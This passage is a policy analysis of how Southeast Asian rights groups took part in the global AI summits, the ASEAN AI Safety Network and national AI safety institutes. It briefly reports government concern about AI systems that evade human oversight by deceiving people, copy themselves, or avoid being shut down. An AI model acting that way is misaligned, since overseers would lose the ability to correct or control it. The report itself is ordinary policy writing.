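Britain convened the first AI summit to consider the technology's risks, "especially at the frontier of development", and how governments could reduce them together (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*). The organisers planned for about 100 people (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). The official list of confirmed attendees includes 46 academic and civil society bodies (UK government, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The only one from Southeast Asia is the National University of Singapore, which is not a rights group. Africa's intergovernmental human rights commission is on the list, but ASEAN's is not. The open letter to Rishi Sunak had complained that the summit was closed to outsiders, and the list supports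 that complaint for the region's rights groups.

In their declaration, governments said that protecting human rights needed attention, along with fairness, privacy and bias. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. To address that danger, they agreed to identify shared safety risks and write policies to manage them, with better testing and more openness from developers, but they set out no comparable work on human rights.

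The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity to an agenda of safety. The summit's most specific government text on frontier AI was the ministers' statement, which Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore signed. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit. The leaders' declaration mentioned human rights as one item in a long list of aims for international cooperation.

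The UK government's official participants list for the Seoul summit, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes nine academic and civil society organisations, none of them Southeast Asian. It also includes Singapore and the Philippines but not Indonesia, even though Indonesia signed the ministers' statement. The list may be incomplete, since it omits eight of the 27 countries that signed. The statement's opening, in the copy that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published as *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), says that the ministers based it on their discussion at the summit, so Indonesia probably took part in some form.

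France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, shifted the focus to the public interest and the digital divide between rich and poor countries. The Paris statement has the strongest language on rights in the series, calling for AI that is "human rights based" and referring to international human rights law. On safety, it mostly praises the two earlier summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments. It leaves out the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, so safety advocates had at least as much reason as rights groups to be disappointed.

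Civil society also had a formal role in preparing for Paris. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations that met for seven months. No Southeast Asian rights group is known to have been among the ten. Governments also gave up little by accepting the rights language. Cambodia's government, which has used its social media rules to silence critics, signed the statement too.

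### New Delhi

India wanted the February 2026 summit to spread the benefits of AI and organised it around seven themes, or "chakras", such as skills, science and access to AI resources. It was the first summit in the Global Majority, a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania, who make up most of humanity.

EngageMedia became involved early, in June 2025, when it was one of six partners in a discussion with Abhishek Singh, the head of India's national AI programme, at the Internet Governance Forum in Oslo. Singh heard suggestions for the summit's themes and for ways to involve outsiders, according to the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi. No other rights group from Southeast Asia is known to have come as close to shaping a summit's agenda. It is unclear what EngageMedia asked for or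 whether it made any difference.

India had already chosen the themes for its AI summit by the time EngageMedia began preparing other groups. On 10 December 2025, EngageMedia held a 90-minute online call with DRAPAC, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) and Tech Global Institute, the hosts named in Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Centering rights and CSO participation at India-AI Impact Summit 2026*. *Centering Rights and CSO Participation at India-AI Summit 2026* (Soriano, 2025) says the call aimed to analyse the seven themes, identify important missing issues and find ways for civil society to take part. EngageMedia's notice calls the summit a "critical forum", so the group evidently thought it worth influencing. None of the four listed speakers worked for a Southeast Asian organisation, which made sense for a briefing on an Indian summit but means the call is better evidence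 of the groups' interest than of their views.

The largest civil society gathering took place alongside the summit. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and rights groups, organised it with the Centre for Communication Governance. About 300 academics, funders and activists came to a closed forum on 16 February, and over 400 people, including officials and company staff, came to a public convening the next day. India recognised the convening as an official satellite event. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* says the organisers helped 52 civil society leaders attend the summit, including some from Southeast Asia.

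Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), a draft programme dated 12 February, lists no speaker from a Southeast Asian rights group, though people from the region may have spoken from the floor. The organisation's press release names seven governments that attended, none of them Southeast Asian. Google and Amazon helped to pay for the event and had speakers on its panels. A group worried about developers' power would want to know this, though it does not show that the companies steered the discussion.

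### What the attendance figures mean

The organisers' regional figures for 17 February add up to about 319 participants. Of these, 98 (31%) came from South Asia, 71 (22%) from North America, 56 (18%) from Africa, 40 (13%) from Europe and 21 (7%) from Latin America. Southeast and East Asia together had about 15 (5%). North America had nearly five times as many, and more than twenty times as many relative to population.

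These percentages are rough because the regional figures leave out at least 80 of the 400 or more participants. If those people came from the same places as the rest, the 5% is about right, but if none came from Southeast or East Asia, the share falls below 4%.

The 15 people also came from every sector, so some may have been officials, academics or company staff. A separate breakdown covers 360 participants and puts 144 of them, or 40%, in civil society. If the same share applied to Southeast and East Asia, the number from civil society would be:

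15 × 0.40 = 6

Those six would have come from a region stretching from Japan to Indonesia. The true number could be higher or lower, because the organisers do not break down each region by sector.

Distance alone does not explain the low figure, since Africa sent almost four times as many people. The organisers had held seven preparatory events, including one in Cape Town and one in Buenos Aires, but none in Southeast Asia. The date was also unfortunate. The convening fell on the Lunar New Year, a public holiday in much of Southeast and East Asia, and Ramadan began during the same week. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that the clash kept important people away from the whole summit, as Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*

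Even exact figures would not measure influence, because one official who helps draft a declaration can affect it more than a hundred people at a side event. Civil society was by far the largest sector at the convening, but the declaration that governments adopted two days later does not contain the words "human rights" or "safety". It recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, could endorse it without promising to change anything.

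The Global Network Initiative claims one success. It contributed to two of India's expert groups and says this helped shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. Speakers of Khmer or Burmese could benefit if the companies keep those commitments. But this is the initiative's own account, and its corporate members had their own reasons to support the commitments.

### Reactions to New Delhi

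Amnesty International criticized the outcome most harshly. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Erika Guevara Rosas, who directs Amnesty's research and campaigns, said the summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for rights. She accused world leaders of praising India's technology while ignoring how the Indian government used it. Amnesty had earlier investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated system in Telangana state that cut thousands of people off from help with food, income and housing. Guevara Rosas wanted governments to ban technologies incompatible with human rights and to give the public a real say.

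Her criticism of the declaration is hard to dispute, because the text contains only voluntary measures. Her claim that strong civil society engagement was "woefully absent from the start" is less convincing, because India had consulted outside groups for months, accredited some of their events and opened the summit to the public. If she meant that these groups had little power over the result, her claim fits the record. However, Amnesty was not speaking for Southeast Asian groups.

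Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, judges the declaration less harshly, calling it "a promising step forward" in the school's *Governing AI Beyond the Hype* (2026). He likes its attention to access, skills and the environment, and notes that it won wider support than the Paris statement. He also acknowledges that voluntary frameworks will be hard to turn into lasting policy, and wants governments to bring grassroots groups into the process. Enriquez does not speak for the region's groups either, but he and Guevara Rosas agree on the declaration's main weakness and disagree mostly about whether it is a start.

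### Attending and setting the agenda

A group that attends a summit has a chance to speak, but it usually has to get involved months earlier to help decide what governments will discuss and what options the draft text will give them. India was collecting ideas for themes by June 2025 and had settled on seven by November. A group that arrived in February could still lobby an official or talk to journalists, but it was probably too late to add surveillance as a theme.

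The people who organised the February convening call this problem a "participation paradox". *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that civil society gets more and more invitations to speak on panels but remains largely shut out of agenda-setting and decisions. In New Delhi, the summit's organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister addressed heads of state and company executives. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute (2026) had noted that the second day of each summit was typically for closed talks between governments and industry.

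Visas and travel costs mainly affect attendance. The next summit will be in Geneva, where these barriers will be uneven for Southeast Asians. Malaysians and Singaporeans can visit Switzerland briefly without a visa, but Indonesians, Filipinos and Thais need one. Many of the region's most active groups are in Indonesia and the Philippines. An activist with criminal charges pending may not be able to leave the country. A travel grant and a letter from the organisers would solve the problem for most others.

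Much of the work of influencing the agenda happens in meetings and comments on drafts, often online, so the main cost is staff time. The Paris working group met for seven months, and a small rights group might take part throughout without learning whether anyone used its suggestions. Paying for that time would probably do more for SAFEnet's influence than paying for a flight.

Unpublished selection criteria affect both who attends and who joins drafting groups. If an organiser turns a group down without giving a reason, the group cannot tell whether it applied late, worked on the wrong subject or annoyed its own government, so it does not know what to change next time. When organisers choose drafting group members without publishing the criteria, they can favour agreeable organisations, and outsiders will struggle to prove it.

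### What Asian participants asked the Swiss for

Switzerland began consulting earlier in its preparations. On 6 May 2026 its Federal Office of Communications co-hosted an online workshop with the two organisers of the February convening. The hosts had planned to meet at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Zambia. More than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government took part, in groups for Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), people in every group wanted the summit to be based on human rights as a binding framework for states and companies.

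The groups wanted the Swiss summit to give priority to nearer harms, including biometric surveillance, the taking of data without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water, but they did not ask it to drop frontier risks. They also asked for travel funding, help with visas and a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda.

The account attributes three requests specifically to the Asian group. Its members asked whether anyone would track the New Delhi commitments and carry them to Geneva. They proposed that every commitment made at the summit have a named owner and a review process, starting with the proposals for individual sessions. They also warned the Swiss not to divert energy from the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

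These requests focus more on procedure than those from the other regions. African participants asked for protection against the extraction of their data, and Latin Americans wanted companies to check their businesses for human rights abuses. The difference may reflect who attended or what the organisers chose to record. The account does not identify the participants, and "Asia" covers far more than Southeast Asia, so there is no basis for attributing these requests to EngageMedia or SAFEnet.

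Participants proposed tracking commitments through a public register with deadlines, a review between summits and some independent monitoring. One model was the traffic-light system that monitors use to follow up the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records. If Indonesia promised to publish a list of its police AI systems by the end of 2027, the register would list the responsible ministry and the deadline. An independent monitor could mark the promise green if the full list appeared, amber if only part of it did, and red if none of it did.

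But a register works only if promises are specific enough for others to tell when they have been broken. In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, and it is difficult to say what would count as failing to do so. Better tracking would therefore require more specific wording, which again depends on influence over the text.

Participants also suggested places where Swiss officials could meet people before the summit, including DRAPAC. The 2026 assembly opened in Manila only weeks later. If the next one follows the usual yearly schedule, it may come too late to affect the Geneva agenda.

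### The UN dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, and a UN scientific panel supplied a report for the discussion. UN member states had agreed to hold the Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology. Unlike the summits, it does not depend on a new host government to choose its purpose each year. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

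Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the dialogue, counted more than 100 countries, 1,800 organisations and other entities, and 2,200 participants, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. That is little more than one person per entity. He acknowledged criticism that the dialogue had not accommodated every member state, and said there had been efforts to pay for people who could not otherwise travel. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said the voices of indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

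Participants at a follow-up meeting on 8 July had similar complaints. They did not know how the organisers had selected contributors or what happened to written submissions. Several civil society organisations said they had no chance to take part, and some consultations struck people as "more monologue than dialogue". Human rights was one of the dialogue's four themes, which gave it more prominence than it had in New Delhi, but participants found the discussion weaker than they had hoped.

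The July meeting grouped participants by subject instead of region and did not attribute remarks to individuals, so there is no separate record of what Asian participants asked for and no way to tell whether anyone from a Southeast Asian rights group spoke. The complaints about access match the barriers that Southeast Asian groups face, but they cannot be attributed to those groups.

One advantage of the UN over the summits is that many of these groups already know how to use its human rights system. It also includes Malaysia and Vietnam, which are missing from all the summit lists. But the UN dialogue produces a co-chairs' summary, which, like the summit declarations, does not bind governments. The dialogue is also open to all governments, so it has to accommodate those that imprison people for what they write online.

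### Plans for 2027

By June 2026, Swiss officials were aiming to hold their summit between April and June 2027 but had not fixed a date, format or scope. They wanted to give the summit series more continuity without duplicating the UN's work, and said hearing people and companies from poorer countries was a priority. In July, Rémy Friedmann of the Swiss foreign ministry said the preparations would consistently link AI governance with human rights and use existing networks instead of creating new ones.

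Friedmann also said that Switzerland would invest in dialogue before regulation or policy. Groups that want binding law could see this as a reason for delay, but he linked it to involving people from the start, which the groups at the May workshop had asked for. The first published draft of the Geneva text will be better evidence than either reading of his remarks. If it includes surveillance commitments that groups proposed beforehand, the consultation will have achieved something that the New Delhi convening did not.

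The summit after Geneva could be harder for rights groups to enter if the United Arab Emirates hosts it, because the country leaves very little room for independent civil society. The Emirates has said that it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but Hickok and her colleagues found that neither plan was confirmed as of March. In May, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting later summits.

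### Joining or staying away

The argument for joining is that governments will write a text with or without rights groups, and if the groups stay away, officials will hear mainly from companies. In New Delhi, Sam Altman answered a question about AI's energy use by saying that it also takes a lot of energy to train a human. Alanoca and Okolo argue that such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society is not actively involved. Someone who had recorded the water shortages in Batam could have given him a concrete reply.

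Taking part has also brought some results. The organisers of the February convening lobbied the Indian government for almost a year, and say this made the summit more open. A group that attends can still condemn the outcome. Access Now held a panel in New Delhi on the security risks of language models and AI agents. It has useful expertise on this subject, and safety advocates would want to hear from it.

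Amnesty's statement comes closest to making the case for a boycott, though it does not call for one. If summits mainly help governments and companies deepen their alliance, a rights group's presence makes that alliance look more respectable. The hosts can advertise the size of the crowd, 600,000 by India's count, and say little about who wrote the declaration. There is also little evidence from the summit series that wider attendance leads to better texts. The Bletchley Park declaration mentioned human rights even though the summit admitted only about 100 people, while the declaration from New Delhi, which was open to the public, did not. The hosts' preferences probably explain this difference better than attendance does, which fits the boycotter's argument that the host decides what the declaration says.

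A boycott has no effect unless people notice it, which is a problem for small groups. If all 15 people from Southeast and East Asia had stayed away from the February convening, the organisers' chart would have shown 0% instead of 5%. Most readers would have assumed the region was uninterested or could not afford to come. To be noticed, the groups would need to announce their refusal together, preferably with better-known organisations, and say what would change their minds.

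The groups have more leverage over Switzerland than they had over India, because Swiss officials have publicly promised to involve poorer countries and to connect AI with human rights. The groups could contribute to the draft while it is still open, and attend only if the Swiss publish selection criteria and make at least one rights commitment specific enough to track. If the Swiss refused, a joint withdrawal would embarrass them, given those promises. It would also leave the groups more time to focus on their own governments, which will decide what effect any Geneva text has at home.

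## What happens when Southeast Asian governments adopt AI safety?

Several Southeast Asian governments now talk about AI safety, and statements by Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, show how broad the term can be. In October 2026 he said that a planned AI Governance Bill would deal with systems that act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. Safety advocates have worried about such systems for years. In November he told parliament about risks to children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). *Govt To Adopt "Two-Pronged" Approach With AI Governance Bill* reports that, in an answer about deepfakes, he mentioned public safety and national interests alongside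 victims' rights.

"Safety" therefore has at least three meanings in the region's politics. Engineers call a model safe if it is reliable and stays under its operators' control. Consumer regulators call a product safe if it does not harm the people who use it. Security officials may call AI safe if it does not disturb public order, as the government defines it. Chua and colleagues describe AI safety broadly as managing the risks associated with AI, which covers all three meanings but does not specify whose risks count.

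A measure can succeed in one of these senses and still violate rights. Suppose a ministry launches a public chatbot and has the developer stop it from discussing a strike at a state-owned factory. Testers try 1,000 times to trick it into answering, and it refuses 999 times. The model is well controlled, and the ministry would say that it protects public order. But it also withholds information that people are entitled to, and does so more thoroughly than a model that refused only 800 times. The same 999 refusals would be welcome if the questions were about making nerve gas. The test measures how well the model obeys, so someone else has to decide whether the instruction was legitimate.

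Protecting users can cause a similar problem. If Malaysia required everyone to show an identity card before using a chatbot, fewer children would use one, but the police might use the records to find out which adult had asked how to leak a document. Under the three-part rights test, the government would have to explain why a less intrusive check, such as confirming a person's age without recording their name, would not be enough.

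### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten adopting governments, including Myanmar's. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit, is not on the list.

The ASEAN AI Safety Network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, according to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* by CADE, a project that helps civil society take part in digital policy. Cooperation is voluntary, and the declaration is not binding. The network supports two existing bodies, a meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance. The summit's closing statement (ASEAN, 2025) gives those bodies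 the central coordinating role, which suggests that officials will keep control of policy.

The leaders put AI safety in the economic chapter of that statement, in a paragraph that gives ASEAN's human rights commission no role. Malaysia, which proposed the network, counted it among the "Priority Economic Deliverables" of its year as ASEAN's chair, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

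CADE's list of the risks that the governments acknowledged includes misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity, but not abuse by the state. Misinformation is a real problem, but governments in the region also often accuse their critics of spreading it, so it matters who decides what is false.

The declaration treats civil society better than ASEAN usually does. It names civil society as a partner, along with universities, companies and foreign governments, and presents AI safety as a way to protect citizens' rights. CADE concludes that civil society is an "integral component" of the network, but the wording it quotes is weaker, since a partner might have a vote on the work programme or only an invitation to a webinar. CADE does not report any reserved seats for civil society, funding for small groups to take part, or complaints procedure for people harmed by AI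 systems.

Officials have since tended to leave civil society out when they describe this work. In a speech in Shanghai, ASEAN's secretary-general linked the network to calls for collaboration among "governments, academia, and industry" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). *ASEAN's AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* (Superamanian, 2026), a set of slides by the head of the digital economy division at ASEAN's secretariat, lists member states, foreign partners and industry as the sources of comments on ASEAN's AI guide. Neither the speech nor the slides set membership rules, and both men may have been abbreviating, but their lists show whom officials think of first.

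Kao also said there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, that would rule out superintelligence, which is more than many safety advocates have obtained from a government. But he proposed no limit on building it, and the network could not enforce one. He later called for ASEAN and China to coordinate more closely on "cross-border data and safety norms". A group such as SAFEnet would want to know what he meant by safety, since China's government also treats political criticism as a threat to public order.

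The network has taken shape slowly. The declaration left the network's operating plan and funding to ASEAN's digital ministers, with Malaysia responsible for drafting a proposal. The ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi in January 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia*. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reports Gobind's announcement that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. In July, Kao was still promising that ASEAN would formally establish the network before the end of the year. It is unclear whether that has happened or who will pay for it. If the network depended on yearly contributions from governments, its staff might hesitate to criticise one of them, while money from AI companies would strengthen the developer-power argument.

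Governments have taken a firmer approach to trade. Kao described the Digital Economy Framework Agreement as legally binding and said governments would sign it in November 2026. The agreement also covers AI, but probably not in a way that would help the rights groups. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, said ASEAN's agreements on AI typically concern economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026).

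### Who do the safety institutes answer to?

Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, studies how to test models and make them safer. It has also tested models jointly with other countries, including in regional languages. ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, describes the institute's approach as business-friendly and focused on practical application.

The institute works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that promotes the digital industry and regulates the media. The agency also houses the office that administers Singapore's law against online falsehoods, under which ministers can order people to correct or remove posts. The institute does not administer that law, but its staff and the office's staff ultimately answer to the same ministry, which therefore oversees both AI safety and safety from online falsehoods.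 This does not mean that the institute's researchers test models for political obedience.

Malaysia announced an AI Safety Institute in 2026, when it launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state company under the Ministry of Digital. The institute will assess and test AI systems, including by attacking them to find weaknesses (red teaming), according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. It will draw on experts from government, industry, universities and research institutions; rights groups are not listed. Gobind also made it responsible for safety standards, risk assessments and incident reporting, according to El Balad's *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي أمام مجلس النواب*, an Arabic report based on Malaysia's national news agency. In late November he told parliament that the government was still developing the institute, so it is too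 early to judge its work.

AI Malaysia oversees the institute and also coordinates the country's adoption of AI, which creates a conflict of interest. A tester who found a dangerous flaw in a hospital's new system might have to report it to the organisation that had encouraged the hospital to buy the system. The ministry could reduce this conflict by letting the institute publish its findings without needing permission.

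Neither description of the Malaysian institute's duties mentions systems used by the police. The institute could usefully test those too, for example by measuring how often a face-recognition system misidentifies people from Malaysia's different ethnic groups. But if officials cited a low error rate as proof that the police could lawfully film a protest, the institute would have made the rights groups' work harder.

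### The case for regional coordination

Chua and colleagues argue that Southeast Asian governments should work together on AI safety before the powers with most of the computing capacity, talent and money settle the rules. The region's governments share problems, including poor data, weak cybersecurity and too few trained people. In ten recommendations, Chua and colleagues call on ASEAN's members to make their approaches compatible without adopting identical laws, and to cooperate on training, research and catastrophic risks. They also call on each government to carry out its existing policies better, collect better data and address the risks of frontier AI.

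Khazanah Research Institute (2025), the Malaysian think tank that Jun-E Tan joined, adds that AI harms cross borders. It gives the example of the region's scam centres, and puts 2023 losses from online scams at 18 to 37 billion dollars. Even if Malaysia had an excellent law, its citizens would still receive scam calls from Myanmar. The institute also thinks a bloc of 700 million people would have more bargaining power with AI companies than any member country alone.

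Rights groups have asked for things other than regional coordination. But suppose several governments buy the same face-recognition system, which often mistakes one Cambodian man for another, and police in Kuala Lumpur arrest a construction worker because of a false match. If the governments coordinated well, Malaysia would report the error, Thailand and Singapore would check their own systems, and together they would press the supplier to fix it. That could prevent many wrongful arrests, and no rights group could achieve it alone.

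The construction worker would still be in a cell, needing a lawyer, a court that will hear his case and perhaps compensation. Participants at the 2025 Kuala Lumpur dialogue asked for a clear route to court and an independent oversight body, and EngageMedia has argued since 2021 that lawmakers should specify prohibited uses. The executive summary by Chua and colleagues does not include remedies, independent oversight or limits on what the state may do with AI. Its recommendations mostly assume that governments want to protect people but lack the means, in which case training more officials helps. But rights groups often face governments that have the means and use them against critics, and training more officials can make that worse.

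The two sets of proposals are compatible, but coordination needs its own limits. In November 2024 Thailand deported six Cambodian opposition activists to face treason charges at home. If the region's governments began to exchange face data or watchlists in the name of AI safety, exiles would have fewer places to go. Officials can warn one another about a faulty system without sharing information about the people it monitors, and a regional agreement could limit them to such warnings.

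The difference in emphasis may partly reflect who took part. Chua and colleagues thank officials from Singapore, Brunei, Cambodia and the Philippines, along with lawyers, foreign researchers and Tan. Their list of contributors includes none of the region's main digital rights groups, although people from civil society joined their roundtables.

### Blocking Grok

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok between 10 and 15 January 2026, showing that they could act quickly against an AI product. Women could be harmed by the sexual images Grok made even if they never used it, so the term "user safety" is too narrow.

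According to the commentary published by CNA, Malaysia had already warned xAI and X, whose safeguards depended largely on people reporting images after they were made. The Philippines treated the "undressing" function as a cybercrime, in the same category as online sexual exploitation of children. To get the blocks lifted, the companies had to show that they were complying with national law and had safeguards that acted before an image was made. The companies promised changes, and by early February all three governments had restored access, Indonesia conditionally.

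The governments acted under existing laws, and they have used similar powers for worse purposes. A 2020 regulation lets Indonesia's ministry block services over child sexual abuse material, but also over anything that disturbs public order. In July 2022 the ministry used this power to block PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam because they had not registered with the government. SAFEnet had campaigned against the regulation. Malaysia's regulator blocked the news site Sarawak Report in 2015, after the site reported on the theft of billions of dollars from a state investment fund. In 2022 the Philippine regulator ordered internet providers to block the news site Bulatlat at the request of the national security adviser, until a court intervened.

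It is unclear whether SAFEnet, ELSAM, the Centre for Independent Journalism or the Foundation for Media Alternatives took a position on the Grok blocks. But a group with their commitments could, without contradiction, support action against the images and oppose the power that the governments used.

The governments had strong reasons to act. Sexual images made without consent violate the privacy and dignity of the people in them, and there were more victims every day. Prosecuting individual users would have taken months and would not have changed the product. The companies were abroad and had not solved the problem after earlier warnings from Malaysia. X announced restrictions four days after Indonesia's block, which probably added to the pressure on the company to act, though it was under pressure from Britain too.

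A rights lawyer would accept that protecting the victims was a legitimate aim but ask whether blocking the whole chatbot was necessary. An order to disable image editing would have left people free to use Grok for translation or homework. A full block would be easier to justify if the companies refused such an order, and much harder once they had disabled the function. The block's direct effects were also limited, since it did not remove images already in circulation or stop someone in another country from making one of a woman in Jakarta. The CNA commentary warns that users may get round bans or move to less regulated services. Most of the benefit therefore came from pressure on the companies.

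The lawyer would object more to the law itself, because a minister who can block anything that disturbs public order can use the same power against a chatbot that undresses children in images and against a newspaper. A better law would let the regulator act at once, but only against a specified harm. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and the order would lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a judge renewed it. Victims could also demand that the company remove the images and pay compensation. Under such a law, Indonesia could still have blocked Grok on 10 January, but a government that wanted to keep Sarawak Report blocked would have had to justify this to a judge within two weeks.

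Judges in the region often defer to governments, so court review is only a partial solution. But it did help Bulatlat, and even when a judge defers, published reasons give journalists and opposition politicians something to challenge.

The CNA commentary also recommends common ASEAN standards to protect people in countries with weak rules. These would help if they gave victims the same remedies everywhere. Common standards for blocking would be riskier, because governments that face few checks at home could cite regional approval for censorship they already wanted.

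### Have the groups gained influence?

Governments' adoption of AI safety has given the groups more openings on paper. The network's declaration names civil society as a partner. ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap (2025) includes plans for regional initiatives on community participation and more dialogue with outsiders. Malaysia held a public consultation on its AI bill, which will include rules on human rights as well as safety, according to El Balad. Xinhua reports that the bill will also set up a system for reporting AI incidents, which resembles what Ramzy M. of SAFEnet wants in Indonesia. But governments elsewhere have also adopted incident reporting, so the resemblance does not show that SAFEnet influenced Malaysia's bill.

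Some leaders have also taken up the critics' language. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is developed and governed, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Manushya Foundation could agree with him. But taking power from companies does not by itself give any to the public, and a government that wants more control over AI wants that control for itself.

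Safety language could reduce the groups' influence if it leads governments to treat AI as a technical matter. Questions about a model's error rate go to engineers, and most of the groups have few engineers. The announced membership of Malaysia's institute fits this worry, but there is no clear case of a group losing a role it had. Companies commented on a confidential draft of ASEAN's AI guide in 2023, two years before the network's declaration, so ASEAN could favour industry without safety language.

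On present evidence, the groups have gained formal recognition but have not demonstrably influenced any decision. The submissions to Malaysia's consultation could change that assessment, particularly if the final bill adopts wording that the Centre for Independent Journalism or Sinar Project proposed. The network's rules on who may attend its meetings and see its drafts could also change it.

The frontier debate has given the groups another way to argue for regulation. Asked in Malaysia's parliament about global calls to slow AI development, Gobind said that the ability to control risks must develop alongside the technology and that the government would introduce its AI bill in early 2027, El Balad reports. A Malaysian group could use the same argument to ask for controls on the government. Malaysia's data protection law exempts the federal and state governments. If the AI bill copied that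 exemption, the construction worker in Kuala Lumpur could not bring a claim under the bill against the police who arrested him, however carefully the new institute had tested the software.

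## Where do rights groups and safety advocates agree?

Maria Ressa is on both sides of this debate. She runs the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. In 2020, a Manila court convicted her of cyber libel under the kind of law that the region's rights groups campaign against. On 22 September 2025, at a UN meeting in New York, she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a set of red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that should be prohibited outright. Ressa also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known safety advocates.

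Her argument starts with social media. She warned that large technology companies trample on facts for profit, that AI helps them spread disinformation faster, and that the lies can decide elections (Malor, *UNGA80*, 2025). The companies have seldom faced consequences for this damage, so they have little reason to stop. In July 2026 she told the UN Global Dialogue that she had watched AI on social media a decade earlier, when it was supposed to connect people but "instead it pulled apart our shared reality" (recording in United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In the Global Call's launch statement, she listed "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violations" together as threats that cross borders and require governments to cooperate (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

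She does not explain how disinformation makes a catastrophe more likely. A possible explanation is that people who cannot agree on what happened will struggle to hold a company responsible for it, and will find it even harder to agree on limits for something more dangerous. Disinformation would then weaken a society's defences before the most capable models arrive. The history of social media supports the first part of this argument, since companies released products whose harms they did not pay for, and regulators were years late. It does not show whether a future model could escape human control.

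Malor's account misleadingly says that about 72% of the world lives under illiberal or authoritarian governments that voters "democratically" elected. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, gives the same percentage for autocracies of every kind, including China and Vietnam, whose ruling parties did not need to manipulate competitive elections to hold power.

### The UN panel

The UN appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, and the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. It also found that AI's benefits will not be shared fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and regulation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel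 Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. One of the panel's seven working groups covers human rights, information and democracy, and another covers security and the environment. Both rights groups and safety advocates can therefore cite the report, which was not true of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

Ressa told the UN General Assembly in June that the members had to reach consensus, so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" (United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), an automatic transcript). Consensus tends to remove contested claims, but some of those claims may have been reassuring, so the process alone doesn't show whether the members' private views are gloomier than the report. She also said that poorer countries understand best how it feels to rely on AI that others designed and run, a complaint that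 participants at the region's own meetings have made too.

But Ressa does not speak for the region's rights groups. The United Nations says the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and neither SAFEnet nor Sinar Project helped choose her. Her organization, Rappler, is a news company rather than a rights group. Her fame gives her access to heads of state that few activists in Jakarta or Phnom Penh have, so she may reasonably choose different priorities.

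### Who signed the Global Call?

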